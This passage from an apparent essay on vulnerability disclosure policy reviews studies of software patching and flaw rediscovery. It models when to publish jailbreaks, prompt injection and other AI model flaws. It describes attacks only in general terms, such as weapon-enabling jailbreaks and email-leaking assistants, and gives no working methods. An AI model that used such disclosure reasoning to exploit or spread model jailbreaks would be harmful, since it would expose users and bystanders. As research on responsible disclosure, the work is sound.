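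Under a shorter secret period, delay hurts the vendor more, because attacks increase once the flaw is public. The vendor then works faster, and sometimes releases the patch exactly when the period ends. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. Vendors often ask for time to do the job properly, and this finding is a reason to ask them for test results as well. Their request for time is more convincing for retraining than for a code fix, since a hurried training run can damage unrelated abilities.

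In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published security flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant over time, disclosure would cut an expected wait of 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

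This strongly supports deadlines in software and fits Project Zero's experience. The support is much weaker for AI models because the study measured patches to code, which a vendor can often speed up by assigning more programmers. A similar study of retraining would need the dates of many reports and repairs, and vendors of hosted models seldom publish them.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* puts more weight on the attacker. It describes a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update and each user decides whether installing it is worth the effort. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. An update can reveal a flaw to the hacker, but that matters less if the hacker could easily have found one anyway.

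AI tools make searching easier, so by this reasoning they strengthen the case for disclosure. The game fits a hosted model better in one respect, because attackers can search for jailbreaks with little effort. It fits worse in that users have no update to install, so their reluctance to install updates doesn't apply.

### How often people found the same flaw before AI tools

The value of keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely others are to rediscover it, which researchers have measured for ordinary software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from a single group of developers, dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits targeted flaws that had no patch when the developers found them. In *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers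 Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They also cite a 2005 paper by Andy Ozment, who counted how often Microsoft credited more than one finder for the same flaw.

| Study | Flaws counted | Share that others also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | One group's exploits, within 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
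| Ablon and Bogart | The same exploits, within a year | 5.76% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same exploits, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | All their data | 12.7% |

The two 2017 studies reached such different results partly because they covered flaws found by different groups. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and researchers who intend to publish look for different kinds of flaws and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to vendors, often for a bounty. People who look for jailbreaks are more like these bounty hunters, because many of them test the same few products in similar ways. Herr and colleagues' figures are therefore probably the better guide to AI models,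 though neither study included any.

In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues counted duplicates using labels in Chrome's bug database. Some of the labeled duplicates came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting a flaw twice. After they checked the records by hand, the duplicate rates for Chrome and Firefox fell slightly. They still count Google's own staff and testing tools as possible finders, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker found the same flaw.

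Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This may overstate how quickly interest in a flaw fades, because nobody can find a flaw in the current version once the vendor has fixed it. But similar discoveries do seem to cluster. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within a few days of each other.

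The RAND data also show more early discoveries than a constant rate would produce. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, so at a constant rate a quarter of them would have been gone after about two years, but a quarter were gone after 18 months. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or whether the code was public, that reliably predicted a long life. A reporter therefore can't safely assume that a particular flaw will stay secret because it looks obscure.

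Herr and colleagues recommend that vendors move fastest on flaws that others tend to rediscover quickly and take more time over the rest. This is sensible, but a vendor would need recent rediscovery data for its own product. All these estimates predate AI-assisted bug-hunting, which has already brought Linux maintainers many duplicate reports, so the old rates are probably best treated as minimums.

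Another reason not to apply them directly to jailbreaks is that someone who rediscovers a jailbreak already has a working attack. Ablon and Bogart found that turning a software flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days, and more than 90 days for a tenth of the exploits.

### A simple model of when to publish

A small model can illustrate how rediscovery affects the best publication date, but its numbers are invented and its inputs are hard to measure in a real case.

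Suppose attackers find a secret flaw at an average rate of λ per month. Once they have it, they do harm worth h per month. If the reporter publishes before there is a fix, the harm is H per month from then on. The fix arrives in month F and ends the harm.

H can be larger or smaller than h, because publication tells more attackers about the flaw but also lets people protect themselves. For a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, H is probably larger, since potential victims can do little to protect themselves. For an assistant that leaks email, H may be smaller if enough customers disconnect their email accounts.

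After t months, the chance that attackers have found the flaw is 1 − e^(−λt). Keeping it secret therefore causes expected harm of (1 − e^(−λt))h per month at that point, compared with H if it is public. This gives a simple rule:

- If H is at least as large as h, secrecy always does less harm, so the reporter should wait for the fix in month F.
- If H is smaller than h, secrecy does less harm only until month t* = −ln(1 − H/h)/λ. The reporter should publish at t* or when the fix arrives, whichever is earlier.

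Setting the two monthly harms equal gives the formula for t*. The table lists t* for three rates of discovery. At a rate of 0.1 per month, for example, attackers find the flaw after ten months on average.

| Harm after publication, as a share of h | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H/h = 0.1 | 21 months | 1.1 months | 3 days |
| H/h = 0.5 | 11.6 years | 6.9 months | 3 weeks |
| H/h = 0.9 | 38 years | 23 months | 10 weeks |

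The lowest rate, 0.005, is roughly what Ablon and Bogart's figure of 5.76% a year implies. At that rate there is rarely a reason to publish before a fix, even one that takes years. If 60% of the rediscoveries in the Harvard figures came in the first month after a report, they imply a much higher rate for that month, about 0.07 for Chrome and 0.14 for Android. Not all of those finders would have been attackers, so 0.1 is a fairly high estimate for the years before AI tools. A rate of 1 might be realistic for a jailbreak that many people are looking for.

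If H is half of h, a 90-day window is best when attackers take a little over four months on average to find such flaws, and a 30-day window is best when they take about six weeks. Tripling the rate of discovery cuts the best window to a third. Project Zero's move from 90 days to 30 would therefore make sense if rediscovery had become about three times as fast and nothing else had changed, but nobody has published a measurement precise enough to show whether it has.

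Publishing at the wrong time adds much more harm when discovery is fast. Suppose retraining takes 12 months and H is half of h. The next table shows the total expected harm over the year, in months of harm at the rate h.

| Publication date | Harm if λ = 0.1 | Harm if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| At t* | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| After 3 months | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| When the retrained model is ready | 5.0 | 11.0 |

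In this example, when discovery is slow, publishing after three months causes almost the same harm as waiting the full year, so a reporter and a vendor have little reason to argue over an extension. When discovery is fast, waiting for the retrained model nearly doubles the harm, while publishing on the first day is only slightly worse than publishing on the best date.

Active exploitation shows that attackers already have the flaw. Secrecy then causes the full harm h from the start, so if H is smaller than h, t* is zero and the reporter should publish at once. If H is larger, waiting is still better under the rule. An example is a dangerous jailbreak that the vendor has seen only one person use.

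A filter that halves both h and H makes the flaw less harmful, but their ratio stays the same, and so does the best publication date, t*. The date changes only if the filter works better against one group of attackers than another. A filter that stops people copying a published prompt but not experts who can reword it reduces H more than h, which makes earlier publication safer. If publishing would show attackers how to defeat the filter, H falls less than h and the reporter should wait longer.

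### When a deadline changes the date of the fix

The comparison so far assumes that the vendor finishes the fix in month F whatever the reporter does. Arora and colleagues' research suggests that this assumption is wrong for software, and the main argument for a firm deadline is that it makes the vendor finish sooner. A reporter may therefore have to threaten to publish even where publishing would do harm.

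Suppose that a vendor under no pressure takes six months, attackers find the flaw at a rate of 0.1 per month, and publication would double the harm rate from h to H. Keeping the flaw secret for six months causes expected harm equal to about 1.5 months at the rate h. A three-month deadline lowers this to 0.4 months if the vendor meets it, but raises it to 6.4 months if the vendor still takes six months.

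A firm deadline then reduces the expected harm only if it works at least 82% of the time. Vendors fixed 95.5% of the flaws that Project Zero reported under its 90-day deadline, so a deadline could plausibly meet that threshold in software, although that figure overstates the deadline's effect because many of those vendors would have finished in time anyway. If only 30% of vendors could retrain within three months, the expected harm would be 4.6, about three times the harm from waiting.

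The threshold is much lower if publication helps people protect themselves. With H at half of h, the same deadline needs to work only 28% of the time. Firm deadlines are therefore easier to defend for prompt injection in an assistant that customers can disconnect than for a dangerous jailbreak. When H is very high, the vendor can also guess that the reporter won't carry out the threat to publish.

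How much a deadline can speed up retraining depends on what is slowing it down. A vendor can hire more people to collect examples and rent more computers for training. It can also move a repair ahead of other projects, which does little harm beyond delaying them. Money helps less when the vendor has to find out what else a new model does badly, and it may not help at all when nobody knows a reliable method, as with removing memorised text. A deadline can still get a filter built sooner in such cases, but the vendor can't promise a date for the root-cause fix.

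Project Zero's 2021 rules gave a vendor that honestly said it needed six months no more time than one that had done nothing. This was harsh, but it stopped vendors from gaining time by proposing a larger repair. Any exception for retraining would need another way to prevent that, such as Mindgard's condition that the vendor protect users in the meantime.

### What the model leaves out

The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that a fix will eventually arrive. None of the AI model flaws in the first table had a confirmed root-cause fix. If F never comes and H is larger than h, the rule is to keep the flaw secret forever. Attackers would almost certainly find it eventually, and the people they harmed would still not know about it.

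One problem is that the model assigns no value to public knowledge beyond helping people avoid attacks. Publication can also help authors in court, customers choosing a supplier, and developers designing the next product. If those benefits are worth b per month, the reporter should use H − b instead of H. This could easily reverse the decision for memorised books, where H is small. A reversal is less likely for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, because a general warning can provide most of the benefit without revealing the working method.

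The model also has only two states, secret and public, while a reporter can publish a warning first and the details later. Each of these would need its own value of H. The model uses a single date for the fix, so it can't represent vendors that finish at different times, and it leaves out the chance of a leak from one of them.

Treating λ as constant is also a simplification, because rediscoveries tend to cluster soon after the first report. Seeing no sign of another finder in the early weeks could be a reason to wait a little longer than t*, but only if the vendor would notice another finder.

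Adding up all the harm also hides who suffers it. Early publication might spare a company's customers many small losses while exposing a few strangers to a severe one, and under the model it would be the better choice if the total harm were lower. People can reasonably reject that tradeoff, particularly when the strangers had no say in the publication date.

Finally, the model covers only flaws that somebody has already reported. Long secrecy, unpaid work and legal risk discourage reporting, and some researchers may sell what they find, publish it without notice or stop looking. A policy that worked well for each reported flaw could still do harm if it reduced the number of reports.
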